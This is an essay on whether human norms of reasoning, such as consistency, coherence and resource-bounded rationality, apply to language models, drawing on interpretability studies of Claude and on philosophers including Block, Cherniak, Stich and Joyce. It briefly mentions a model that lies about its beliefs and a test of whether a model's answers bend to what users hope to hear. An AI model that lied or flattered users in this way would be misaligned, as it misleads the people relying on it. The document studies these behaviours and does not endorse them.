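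It is still unclear how language models add in general. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a version of the Clock for three mid-sized models. But *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites work suggesting that models rely on many neurons that each apply a rule of thumb, rather than on a single algorithm. It also cites a study in which the circuit that handled plain sums failed on word problems and computer code. A model may therefore have more than one procedure for what looks to us like the same task.

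### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds an intelligent conversation without doing anything we would call thinking. Its memory contains every possible exchange up to some length and a sensible reply to each. When someone types a sentence, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needs the machine to be conceivable, because his claim is that intelligent behaviour does not guarantee an intelligent process.

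If the stored replies are true and consistent, the machine's outputs comply with norms on truth and consistency. The machine neither follows nor breaks norms on reasoning, because whoever wrote the replies did all the reasoning in advance.

Millière and Buckner explain that language models are not literally machines of this kind. Models do memorize some passages word for word, but they can memorize only so much, and they produce text that does not appear in their training data. A more careful sceptic can accept this and say that models only interpolate, meaning that they handle new cases only when these closely resemble cases from training. Some evidence supports this view, since small changes to the wording of a problem sometimes make a model's performance collapse. Millière and Buckner warn, however, that failures can mislead as well as successes. For example, a pupil who can add may still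 get a sum wrong because of a smudged digit.

Good answers can lead people to credit a machine with reasoning that it doesn't do. People who commit the redescription fallacy make the opposite mistake and rule out abilities because of how a model was trained. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyming is a useful test, since we might expect a system that produces one word at a time to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to that word.

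The researchers found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed it in others. One clear case refutes the claim that training to predict the next token rules out planning, but it does not show that the model plans in most of its writing.

A model's design alone can still rule out some abilities. Mathematicians can prove that a transformer under certain constraints cannot carry out particular computations, no matter what training rewards or what weights result.

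### Answers pooled from many people

Many of a model's answers probably come from something between a lookup and a chain of reasoning. If a user asks whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, a model can answer yes at once, and it is very unlikely to have gone through the proof first. It more probably draws on the many texts that describe the theorem as proved. Texts relevant to the question would count for more, as would the kinds of source that led to accurate answers in post-training. This account is partly speculative, but it would explain how a model can be more reliable than most of the people whose writing it learned from.

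Pooling sources works well when their errors are independent. If 101 sources each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copied the same source, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. A legend spreads by copying, so repeating it on more websites adds no evidence.

Most people who know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true have never read the proof, and they are not unreasonable for relying on mathematicians. It would be odd to hold a model to the norm "check the proof yourself" when we excuse nearly everyone else from it. The standards for relying on testimony, such as giving more weight to experts and not counting copies of one report as independent evidence, are more relevant. Whether a model meets them depends on how its training weighted its sources, which users generally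 cannot see.

Pooling cannot be the whole explanation, because models also answer questions that require combining facts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so in this case an inference and a shortcut both supported the same answer.

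### The claim of seven differences

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* makes a much more general case that models and people reach judgments differently. It divides human judgment into seven stages and pairs each with a stage in a language model.

| Difference | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Senses and social cues | A text prompt |
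| Parsing | Recognizing objects, people and intentions | Splitting text into tokens |
| Experience | Memories, intuitions and learned concepts | Patterns in the numbers that stand for tokens |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | Statistical computation in the network's layers |
| Causal reasoning | Reasoning and combining information | Combining the text in the context |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own errors and confidence | Forced confidence and invented answers |
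| Value | Judgment that reflects what matters to the person | Prediction of probable text |

A model that handles only text has never felt pain or watched a glass fall, and it has no stake in whether its answer is true. A doctor who has examined patients can notice when a textbook description doesn't fit the one in front of them, but a model that receives only a written summary can't check the description against the patient. Norms that require people to observe things firsthand therefore don't apply to it in the same way.

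The claim that models merely take a random walk through a graph of words, with no representation of what is true, is the weaker part of the case. Every system that samples one token at a time takes such a walk, because the term describes only how a system selects words from its probabilities, not how it computes them. A program that did column addition perfectly and then sampled its answer one digit at a time would also fit the description. Inferring from the walk that there is no reasoning behind it is close to the redescription fallacy, and the Texas experiment is direct evidence against that conclusion.

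*Epistemological Fault Lines* also pairs the stages unevenly. It compares the human ability to make sense of a situation with a model's splitting of text into tokens, and gives the example of "therapist" split into "the rapist". But tokenization is only a model's first step, more like light striking the retina than like recognizing a face. Later layers can put the pieces back together. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms. Features for preeclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy, became active although the word did not appear in the prompt. Suppressing these features changed which symptom the model suggested asking about.

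A model reading a transcript of a conversation may miss sarcasm that a listener would hear in the speaker's voice. A person reading the transcript would not hear the voice either, so a fair comparison would give both the same input. *Epistemological Fault Lines* says that models have improved at detecting sarcasm but usually remain worse at it than people, and that their performance is fragile. It also acknowledges that some models now accept images and sound, but describes their access to the world as derivative because they do not explore it with a body. That difference is real, but it does not show which judgments need a body.

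Claude also has a crude way of monitoring whether it can answer a question, so the contrast with humans in metacognition is too strong. According to Anthropic, Claude has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names switch this circuit off. Claude therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the familiarity features, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess. The mechanism is crude because it responds to whether a name is familiar, which doesn't always match whether Claude can answer correctly.

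Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the paper's three authors, describes some of the experimental evidence in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but people justified theirs with facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. He concludes that the models reach their ratings by a different process.

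The experiment shows that models and people justify their ratings differently, but it cannot establish that they reach them differently, because a justification may not describe the process behind a rating. Claude's account of carrying the one would have made its arithmetic look more human than it was. A model could also reach a rating much as a person does and justify it in a way that sounds unlike a person. To learn how the models rate sources, the researchers would need to change one fact at a time, such as a newspaper's record of corrections, and see which changes affect the ratings.

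### What agreement in answers supports

If a model and a historian give the same correct dates for a hundred battles, both comply with the norm of truth on those questions, however the model produced its answers. But their agreement doesn't show that the model weighed the sources as the historian did, so it gives no reason to apply the norms for weighing sources to the model. It also doesn't show whether the model will answer the next hundred questions correctly.

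Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, express this last problem with a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All their answers fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

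Someone who follows addition answers 125 when asked for 68 plus 57, while someone who follows quus answers 5. No one can tell from their past answers which rule they were following. Testing larger numbers does not help, because another rule could always match addition up to the largest number tested and differ just beyond it.

The puzzle applies to people as much as to models, because nobody has done every possible sum. Barman and colleagues point out that other speakers keep correcting a person who goes wrong, whereas a model under test only answers a fixed list of questions. This contrast is weaker outside tests, where developers and users correct models too. The puzzle alone is no reason to think that people follow the rule of addition and models don't.

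Barman and colleagues found that models got nearly every sum right when the numbers were no longer than those they were trained on, but that accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The rule for addition is the same at any length, so one would expect a system that had learned it to get worse gradually, as a tired person does. They also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many let models handle longer numbers, some much longer, but none removed the collapse.

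Knowing the mechanism can help predict where such failures will occur. Claude's two paths give the right answer to 36 plus 59 only if the estimate is within about 5 of the true sum. For ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be just as close to a sum in the billions, unless other paths determined more of the digits. Column addition handles longer numbers by repeating the same step more times, without needing more precision. Someone who knew both methods could therefore predict, before any test, which was more likely to fail on long sums.

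Unfamiliar cases can also favour one explanation over another. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A model might have learned this grammatical rule or a shortcut that matches the verb to the nearest noun. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences with the subject right next to the verb, where both methods give the same result. The models still chose the correct verb when many words separated it from the subject, which favours the rule. In a separate experiment, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model no longer made verbs agree reliably, which shows that it had been using that information.

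An experimenter can test whether a model follows a norm about how to reach conclusions without fully understanding how the model works internally. For example, to find out whether a model's conclusions depend on what its user hopes to hear, the experimenter can keep the evidence the same, change only the stated hope, and see whether the answer changes.

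## How to tell whether a norm holds for every kind of mind

An experiment can show whether a model follows a norm, but not whether it ought to. A test might show that a model contradicts itself in one conversation out of twenty, but that is a fault only if the norm against contradiction applies to models. Philosophers disagree about what would make it apply. The norm might follow from the aim of having true beliefs, or from what it takes to have beliefs at all. It might hold only for minds with certain limits, or there might be no norms that all minds share.

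### The aim of truth

Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so anyone who holds both has at least one false belief. We can know this without knowing anything about their memory, senses or upbringing. Hofweber and colleagues use this reasoning to derive the norm against contradiction from the aim of truth. They conclude that the norm applies to language models trained to be truthful as well as to people, and use a theorem about accuracy to extend the conclusion to degrees of belief.

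This account also explains why some models might be exempt from the norm of consistency. Base models learn from text in which people contradict one another, so a model that captured the text perfectly would reproduce the contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a demand for consistency would work against such a model's task. People, however, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. On this account, whether the norm applies to a mind depends on what the mind is supposed to represent, not on what it is made of.

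The aim of truth doesn't determine how much evidence a belief needs. It involves both gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones, and these goals can conflict. For example, a doctor looking at an unclear scan has to decide how strong the evidence must be before believing that there is a tumour. A lower threshold will give the doctor more true beliefs about tumours but also more false ones. The aim of truth also doesn't provide a method for finding errors. When two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, but finding out which may take more time than the matter deserves.

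### Rationality as a condition of having beliefs

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that we can understand people as having beliefs only if we find them largely rational. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, quotes Davidson's claim that intelligently attributing beliefs commits us to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in a person's behaviour. Dennett thought that our grounds for attributing any beliefs weaken as we uncover apparent irrationality.

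Cherniak imagines a man who seems to believe that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that he will drown if the dam breaks. He wants to live, but he never concludes that the dam will break, so he stays where he is. One such failure might be absent-mindedness. But if he never drew any useful conclusion from anything he believed, attributing beliefs to him would not help us predict what he does, and we would have no reason to attribute them. This argument doesn't depend on human biology, so it should hold for any believer.

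It is hard to decide how rational a mind must be to have beliefs. Davidson doubted that we could clearly identify someone who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, but Cherniak replies that people often have such preferences. Many people also accept the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether they imply Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers that nobody had proved when Cherniak wrote. If believers had to be perfectly rational, none of these people would have beliefs. Cherniak therefore requires only minimal rationality, which means a believer must make some of the sound inferences that seem useful to it and remove some of the inconsistencies that arise.

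Which inferences a believer should make depends partly on its memory. Someone who is thinking both that trumpet music angers the landlord and that they are now playing the trumpet should see at once that their playing angers the landlord. Missing this conclusion is less serious if they have not yet thought of the two facts together. Cherniak bases this difference on the structure of human memory and says it is easy to imagine believers whose memory is structured differently. In a language model, the comparable difference might be between two facts in the same context and two facts from separate training documents.

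This condition is too weak to replace the ordinary norm against contradiction. People who contradict themselves about the date of a meeting still clearly have beliefs, so the condition doesn't explain what is wrong with their contradiction. Even this condition is open to dispute, because Stich (1990), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, rejects the claim that widespread irrationality is conceptually impossible.

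### Norms that depend on a mind's limits

Every physical mind has finite time and memory. Cherniak points out that this would be true even of a creature that could use the whole galaxy's resources until the end of the universe. But minds differ in how much time and memory they have, so a good method for one may be bad for another.

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon argued that rational ways of deciding must suit both the mind that uses them and that mind's environment. One such way is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose one of seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, they may take it without looking at the other five. Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed Simon's idea by looking for simple rules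 that ignore most of the available information but work well in a particular environment.

Lieder and Griffiths state the idea mathematically. Leaving out some details, the best method for a mind is the one, among all the methods it can carry out, with the highest value of

E[*u*(result)] − E[cost]

Here *u* is the value of the resulting judgment or decision, the cost is the value of the time and mental resources the method uses, and E stands for the expected, or average, amount. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points and a wrong one nothing. A rough estimate is right 80% of the time and has a cost of 2 points, so its expected net value is 78. A full calculation is right 95% of the time but has a cost of 20, so its expected net value is 75 and the estimate is the better method. For a mind that can do the same calculation at a cost of 5, the calculation is better, because its expected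 net value rises to 90.

Accounting for the time that thinking takes can reverse a conclusion about how well people think. In experiments with simple visual judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, people gather more evidence than would maximize their rate of reward. By that standard they decide too slowly, although psychologists have often concluded that people think too little and decide too quickly.

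It is less clear that the formula provides a norm. Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as making the best use of the mind's limited resources. But Lieder and Griffiths describe their approach as a tool for modelling how people think, not as a new standard for judging it. People whose methods fit the formula may still not reason as they should, because *u* can stand for anything a person values. If it includes peace of mind, the best method may be wishful thinking. The formula gives an epistemic norm only if *u* measures accuracy, so this account takes its goal from the aim of truth.

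Someone who takes this approach also risks excusing every mistake by supposing that avoiding it would have taken too many resources, but this isn't inevitable. Thorstad (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, takes the same general approach to language models and defends some of their alleged biases while counting others as faults.

### Laws and tools

The accounts based on truth and on limits may both be right, but about different norms, even though they seem to compete. Yudkowsky's *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* explains the difference with a maze. The direct path from A to C is never longer than the path through B. This is a law, and it is true whether or not the people in the maze know which path is which or care about distance. It gives them a reason to take the direct path only if they can identify it, want to walk less and have no need to avoid stairs.

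A tool is a method that someone can carry out. For example, people who have trouble remembering their route can keep their left hand on the wall as they walk. This will get them out of any maze whose walls connect the start to the exit, though perhaps not by the shortest path. The best method depends on the walker, even though the shortest path is the same for everyone.

This is close to the distinction between a standard and advice, except that Yudkowsky regards laws as facts first and norms second. No heat engine can be more efficient than the physicist Sadi Carnot's ideal engine, whether or not anyone cares about engines. That fact becomes a standard for someone who wants to build a better engine. Similarly, contradictory beliefs always include a falsehood, and this fact becomes a standard for a mind that aims to have true beliefs.

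In a conversation that Yudkowsky quotes, David Chapman asks whether it is good to have a norm that nobody can meet even in principle. Yudkowsky answers that an ideal can reveal room for improvement. Someone who knows that the left-hand rule doesn't always find the shortest path through a maze might write a phone app that maps the maze. He accepts that ideals can also mislead people who forget the assumptions behind them. An investment firm might treat the risks of its mortgage securities as independent because this makes the mathematics neater, and then go bankrupt when many of the securities fail together.

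### No norms common to all minds

Stich argues that different people may reason in very different ways, and that no universal standard, not even accuracy, determines which way is best. In a summary of his book, Stich (1991) asks readers to imagine a genie who offers to give them more true beliefs and fewer false ones. He thinks most people would not find the offer especially tempting if they understood what truth is.

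Stich starts by assuming that beliefs are brain states. A brain state can be true only if something connects it with a claim about the world, and many such connections are possible. We normally count the belief "Thales drank water" as true if a certain ancient philosopher drank H₂O. But we could instead connect it with the claim that he drank either H₂O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid with a different chemical make-up. Stich calls a belief TRUE* if it is correct under this unusual interpretation. He holds that we care about truth and not TRUTH* largely because of an accident of culture and history, and that we have no good reason to value one above the other for its own sake.

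Stich also doesn't think that true beliefs are always the most useful. *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism* (Labinaz, 2016) describes Stich's example of Harry, who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45. Harry catches the plane, which crashes and kills him. If he had wrongly believed that it left at 8:15, he would have missed it and survived. Stich concludes that we should judge a way of reasoning by how well it helps people get whatever they value for its own sake. The same way of reasoning may then be better for one person and worse for another.

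Labinaz replies that a false belief would have saved Harry only by accident, so the case doesn't show that any method of acquiring false beliefs would regularly help people. A true belief that the plane was going to crash would also have saved him, and a method for finding out such things would be useful again and again. Labinaz also objects that Stich never describes the alternatives to truth in enough detail for anyone to aim at them or compare their benefits.

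Stich's view also contains a universal standard, though not an epistemic one. Labinaz cites Michael Bishop's observation that Stich judges every way of reasoning by whether it is likely to bring about what someone values. This test could apply even to a language model that values nothing, because Stich allows the evaluation to depend on whichever person's interests are relevant. People who ask a model about the safe dose of a medicine presumably want the true answer, so accuracy would still matter in most cases that concern users.

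### Whether "ought" implies "can"

People have no obligation to do what they are unable to do, such as lifting a fallen tree off a stranger with their bare hands. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can". Applied to beliefs, it seems to conflict even with the norm against contradiction, because checking many beliefs for consistency can take too long. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check 140 independent beliefs. Those beliefs have 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², possible combinations of true and false. The encyclopedia calls these combinations pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, which a computer could compare quickly. Comparing pairs isn't enough, because three or more beliefs can conflict even when any two of them are compatible.

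A person's beliefs may contain a contradiction that they could never have found. If this inability cancels the norm against contradictory beliefs, they have not broken it, but if it only excuses them, they have broken the norm without being to blame. Cherniak leans towards the first view, at least for inferences. He says we cannot require people to make inferences that are not feasible for them, and that failing to make them is no evidence that a person lacks beliefs.

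Whether a norm holds for a mind that cannot meet it depends on the norm's role. As a standard, consistency still applies to such a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes saying that very young children cannot run a mile in under four minutes from saying that they are not excellent runners. Their inability explains why they fall short of excellence, but it doesn't make them excellent. Similarly, contradictory beliefs include a falsehood, however hard it is to find. If being unable to meet the standard cancelled it, a new method that found more contradictions would not bring anyone closer to meeting it.

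It is pointless to advise people to do something they can't do. Inability also usually excuses people from blame, but not always. Drunk drivers may be unable to judge distances, but we still blame them for getting drunk before driving.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of ideal standards often say people should come as close to the ideal as they can, and compare their ideals with models in physics that leave out friction. This standard works for ranking thinkers, since an adult who checks more beliefs for consistency may be more rational than a child who checks few, but it is less reliable as advice. Cherniak argues that even trying to be perfectly consistent would be irrational for a limited creature, because it often has better uses for its time. For example, someone who spends a week looking for contradictions in their beliefs about football has less time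 to question a doubtful diagnosis.

More advice can also apply to a more capable mind. On Cherniak's account, people ought to make all the inferences that are feasible for them and that seem useful given their goals. A machine that can feasibly make more of these useful inferences should therefore do so. For example, a person has more useful ways to spend time than comparing 9,730 pairs of beliefs, but a program that could do it in a second might have no good reason to skip it.

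Claims about what a language model can do should specify the conditions. A model may fail to multiply two long numbers unaided but succeed with a calculator or after further training. Advising it to use a calculator is pointless if it doesn't have one. But its developers can provide one, so the model's inability doesn't excuse them.

### Four questions

Taken together, the accounts above suggest four questions to ask before applying a human norm to another kind of mind. None of the writers discussed here proposes these questions as a test.

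1. Does the norm's justification mention facts about the thinker?
2. Do those facts hold of the other mind?
3. Can that mind comply?
4. When it complies, does accuracy improve under test?

The justification of the norm against contradiction depends on only one fact about the thinker, that it has beliefs that aim at truth. The norm is therefore a standard for every mind with such beliefs, even one that cannot fully meet it. The remaining questions matter only for advice on how to meet the standard.

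Most advice depends on facts about the thinker, but some of these facts are true of every physical mind. "Don't spend an hour on a question that is worth a minute" depends on having limited time, so it probably applies to anything that thinks. Advice that depends on tiredness or embarrassment applies to fewer minds. If the relevant facts aren't true of a particular mind, the original reason for the advice fails, but there may be another reason to follow it, as there is for writing out the steps of a problem.

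To find out whether a mind can comply with a norm, we have to distinguish complying from claiming to comply. If a user tells a model to ignore its first impression, the model may write that it has done so but reach its answer the same way it would have without the instruction.

Testing is necessary because a rule may fail despite a plausible justification or work despite a poor one. The tester needs questions with known answers and a fair comparison. For example, reconsidering an answer takes extra time, so the tester should compare it with another use of the same time. Such a test assumes that accuracy is the goal, so it would not persuade anyone who shares Stich's doubts about truth.

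### Sleeping on it before deciding

A woman receives a curt email from a colleague late one evening and concludes that he meant to insult her. A friend tells her to sleep on it before deciding. The usual reasons for this advice are that anger fades overnight and that a rested person thinks more clearly.

Both reasons depend on facts about the woman that don't apply to a language model. Suppose she asks a chatbot whether the email was an insult and leaves the conversation open until morning. Unless the developer replaces the model overnight, its weights stay the same, and so does its context, including every angry message she typed. The model therefore gives each possible answer the same probability as before, so the delay has no effect. Sampling might produce a different answer in the morning, but it was just as likely to do so a second after the first answer.

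Hostile language in a model's context can make its answers more hostile, which one could argue is comparable to anger. But this influence doesn't fade with time, because the words remain in the context.

The model can therefore wait, but it has no reason to. The nearest equivalent to a night's sleep is a fresh context. The woman could start a new conversation and paste in the email without her angry comments. This would remove material that might have distorted the answer, including the model's own earlier reply. Assuming some of the earlier text is misleading, removing it helps because that text influences the model's later answers, not because of rest or fading emotion.

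A fresh context also removes information that a person would keep, so starting one is more like asking a stranger than like sleeping on the question. In the morning, the woman still remembers that her colleague writes to everyone like that, but the model will know it only if she includes it in the new conversation. A fresh context can also preserve the distortion. If she copies in a summary the model wrote in the old conversation, that summary may already describe the email as an insult.

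Researchers could test whether starting afresh improves accuracy. They could collect emails whose senders had recorded what they meant, and write an angry conversation about each one. They could then compare the model's answers about what the sender meant when it is asked immediately, after a night's delay, a second time in the same conversation, and in a new conversation with a neutral account of the same facts. The delay should make no difference except by chance. More accurate answers in the new conversation than on the second attempt would support the advice to start afresh on heated questions. In many products the model cannot open a new conversation by itself, so the advice would be for the user or the developer.

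### Contrary rules for the same standard

Two minds may need opposite rules to meet the same standard. Suppose two people in Yudkowsky's maze arrive at the same junction. Ann has a poor memory and is following the left-hand rule, which means keeping her left hand on the wall, while Ben has a map with the shortest path marked on it. The owner of the maze truthfully tells them that the right turn is on the shortest path. Ben should turn right, but Ann should still turn left. If she leaves her wall once and then goes back to her rule, she may walk forever around a separate block of walls.

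The four questions give a reasonable result here. The justification for the left-hand rule depends on the walker having a poor memory, which doesn't matter to someone with a map. Taking the shortest path requires the walker to keep identifying it, which Ann can't do. So neither rule applies to everyone, even though both people are trying to get out and the shortest path is the same for both.

The accuracy test has to cover the whole method. If a tester made Ann turn right at only this one junction, the result might be terrible because she would be combining parts of two methods that don't fit together. This would not mean that the shortest path is a bad path. Similarly, a piece of advice can work well with a person's other habits but badly with a model's.

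Two people can also need opposite advice about confidence. Suppose Ann says she is 90% sure of predictions that come true 70% of the time, while Ben says he is 70% sure of predictions that come true 90% of the time. Ann should state less confidence and Ben should state more. The norm "adjust your confidence to your record" applies to both of them, whereas "be less confident" and "be more confident" each apply to only one.

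Whether two minds share a rule therefore depends on how abstractly we describe it. This is a problem for the four questions, because a sufficiently abstract rule will always pass. "Use whichever method works best for you" holds for every mind, but it is too vague to guide any of them. The questions are useful only for rules specific enough to follow.

They also assume that the minds share a standard. If Ben used a wheelchair and the shortest path included stairs, he and Ann could agree about the length of every path and still disagree about which was best. Two doctors could likewise agree on the evidence from a scan but disagree about how much evidence they need before believing there is a tumour. An accuracy test wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they would first have to agree on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed tumour.

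## Consistency and coherent degrees of belief

A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain has made a mistake, whatever the weather turns out to be. A chatbot that gives the same two figures seems to have made the same mistake. Whether it has depends on why the two figures should add up to 100%, and on whether a chatbot's figures express degrees of belief.

### The two norms

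The norm of consistency applies to full beliefs and forbids believing both a proposition *p* and its negation, not-*p*. The norm of coherence applies to credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1, and requires them to obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no credence is below 0 and every logical truth has a credence of 1. If two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. So the credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to 1, and nobody should be more confident of heavy rain than of rain.

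Hofweber and colleagues point out that a credence is not a belief about a probability. For example, someone can be 99% confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

A thinker with coherent credences can still have inconsistent beliefs. Suppose that believing something means having a credence above 0.95 in it, and that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. A coherent thinker has a credence of 0.999 that any given ticket will lose, and so believes this of every ticket, while also believing that one ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs can't all be true. But the thinker will never believe both *p* and not-*p*, because two credences that add up to 1 can't both be above 0.95. A norm against contradicting oneself in this way is therefore easier to defend than a norm against all inconsistent sets of beliefs.

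### The accuracy argument

Contradictory beliefs always include a falsehood, but credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are not true or false. To extend the argument from the aim of truth to credences, Hofweber and colleagues use a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It needs a measure of how far credences are from the truth, and the usual choice is the Brier score:

BR = (*v*(*p*₁) − *c*(*p*₁))² + … + (*v*(*p*ₙ) − *c*(*p*ₙ))²

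Here *c* is the credence in each proposition, and *v* is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and someone with credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood scores 0.

Suppose the forecaster has a credence of 0.6 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p*. If *p* is true, the score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If *p* is false, the two terms change places and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way, so the forecaster would be closer to the truth with the second pair.

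The same adjustment works for any such pair. If the two credences add up to 1 + *d*, subtracting *d*/2 from each lowers the score by *d*²/2 whether *p* is true or false. In the example, *d* is 0.2, so the score falls by 0.02. Joyce proved more generally that for any credences that break the axioms, some coherent credences are more accurate in every possible case. Under the Brier score, no change to coherent credences makes them more accurate in every case. For instance, moving from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the score from 0.18 to 0.08 if *p* is true but raises it from 0.98 to 1.28 if *p* is false.

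None of this argument's premises are about brains, memory, or how the thinker arrived at the credences. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the argument applies to a language model exactly as it does to a person, if the model has credences and they aim at accuracy.

The argument depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose exactly one of three runners will win a race, and we add up the plain differences from the truth instead of their squares. Credences of ⅓ in each runner would then be off by ⅔ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 1⅓ in total, while credences of 0 in each would be off by only 1, whoever won. Someone who is sure that one of the runners will win but gives none of them any chance is incoherent, yet by this measure they would be more accurate than someone with credences of ⅓.

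There is good reason to reject plain differences as a measure of error, however, because they give a thinker a reason to exaggerate. Someone who is 70% confident of rain should expect to do better by moving to complete certainty, since the expected error falls from 0.42 to 0.30. On the Brier score, the same move raises the expected error from 0.21 to 0.30, so the thinker has no reason to exaggerate. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". This defence of the Brier score also applies to any thinker.

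Another argument for coherence is that incoherent beliefs can lose a person money. If someone regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, they will pay $1.20 for two tickets that together pay $1, which guarantees the seller a 20-cent profit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how incoherent a forecaster is. But the betting argument gives a reason to be coherent only to thinkers who bet and have something to lose. The accuracy argument assumes less about the thinker, so it is a better basis for a norm that also covers machines.

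### Finding a model's credences

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to propositions. The probability that the next word is "rain" is not a degree of belief that it will rain. Hofweber and colleagues bridge this gap by asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and looking at how likely it is to agree:

credence in *p* = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

*A* is the total probability that the model assents, with words such as "yes", "sure" or "indeed", and *D* is the total probability that it dissents. If a model assents with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2, and otherwise replies that it can't discuss the matter, its credence is *A*/(*A* + *D*) = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Dividing by *A* + *D* keeps the evasive replies from counting as doubt. A researcher might approximate this by comparing only "yes" with "no".

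Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*", because these combine assent with a comment on the model's own confidence. Keeping the two apart lets researchers check whether the comment matches the credence. Their definition of credence also doesn't require the probability of assenting to not-*p* to equal the probability of dissenting from *p*. A model's credences can therefore be incoherent, and finding out whether they are requires an experiment. They add that the definition captures only the beliefs a model reveals, so it would fail for a model that lies.

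A greater difficulty is that the result may change with the wording of the question. Suppose the model's credence is 0.8 when the question is whether a bridge is safe and 0.4 when the question is whether the bridge is not safe. These credences add up to 1.2. The model might have incoherent beliefs, or it might have a stable credence of 0.7 that the bridge is safe and a slight tendency to agree with any question, which adds 0.1 to both answers. The definition counts that tendency as part of the credence. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires a measure of belief to track the state of the world that a sentence describes rather than the sentence's superficial features. If every rewording gave a very different number, the model would have no single credence in the bridge's safety to which the axioms could apply.

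*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses 16 different prompts to question models about each of 500 cases in three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments). For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicts the others well. It ranks pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One probability that these models state directly provides over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models' answers are much less consistent with each other.

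Reasoning models complicate the definition further. They write a chain of thought before they answer, so the probability of "yes" straight after the question is little evidence of the model's credence. *Beliefs and Behavior* tested two models by sampling several chains of thought about the same case and asking repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the chains of thought. If each running instance is a separate believer, the differing answers are different believers' credences, but if the believer is the set of weights, its credence is presumably something like an average over all the reasoning it might write.

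### Incoherent text

Hofweber and colleagues exempt base models from the norm of consistency because these models learn from contradictory text, while people learn from a coherent world. The exemption also covers credences, so a base model might well have credences above 0.5 in both *p* and not-*p*. The exemption doesn't cover models trained to be truthful.

The contrast between language models and people can't be explained by the sources they learn from. A historian who has read only conflicting chronicles of a battle has also learned from incoherent text, and we still expect the historian not to believe that both sides won. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, because they hold that conflicting evidence is still evidence about a coherent world.

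Learning from contradictory text also doesn't make a model's token probabilities incoherent. After any question, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. A base model might correctly predict that 60% of people answer "yes" when asked whether a bridge is safe, and that 60% answer "yes" when asked whether it is unsafe. These predictions conflict only if we read them as credences about the bridge rather than as predictions about what people write.

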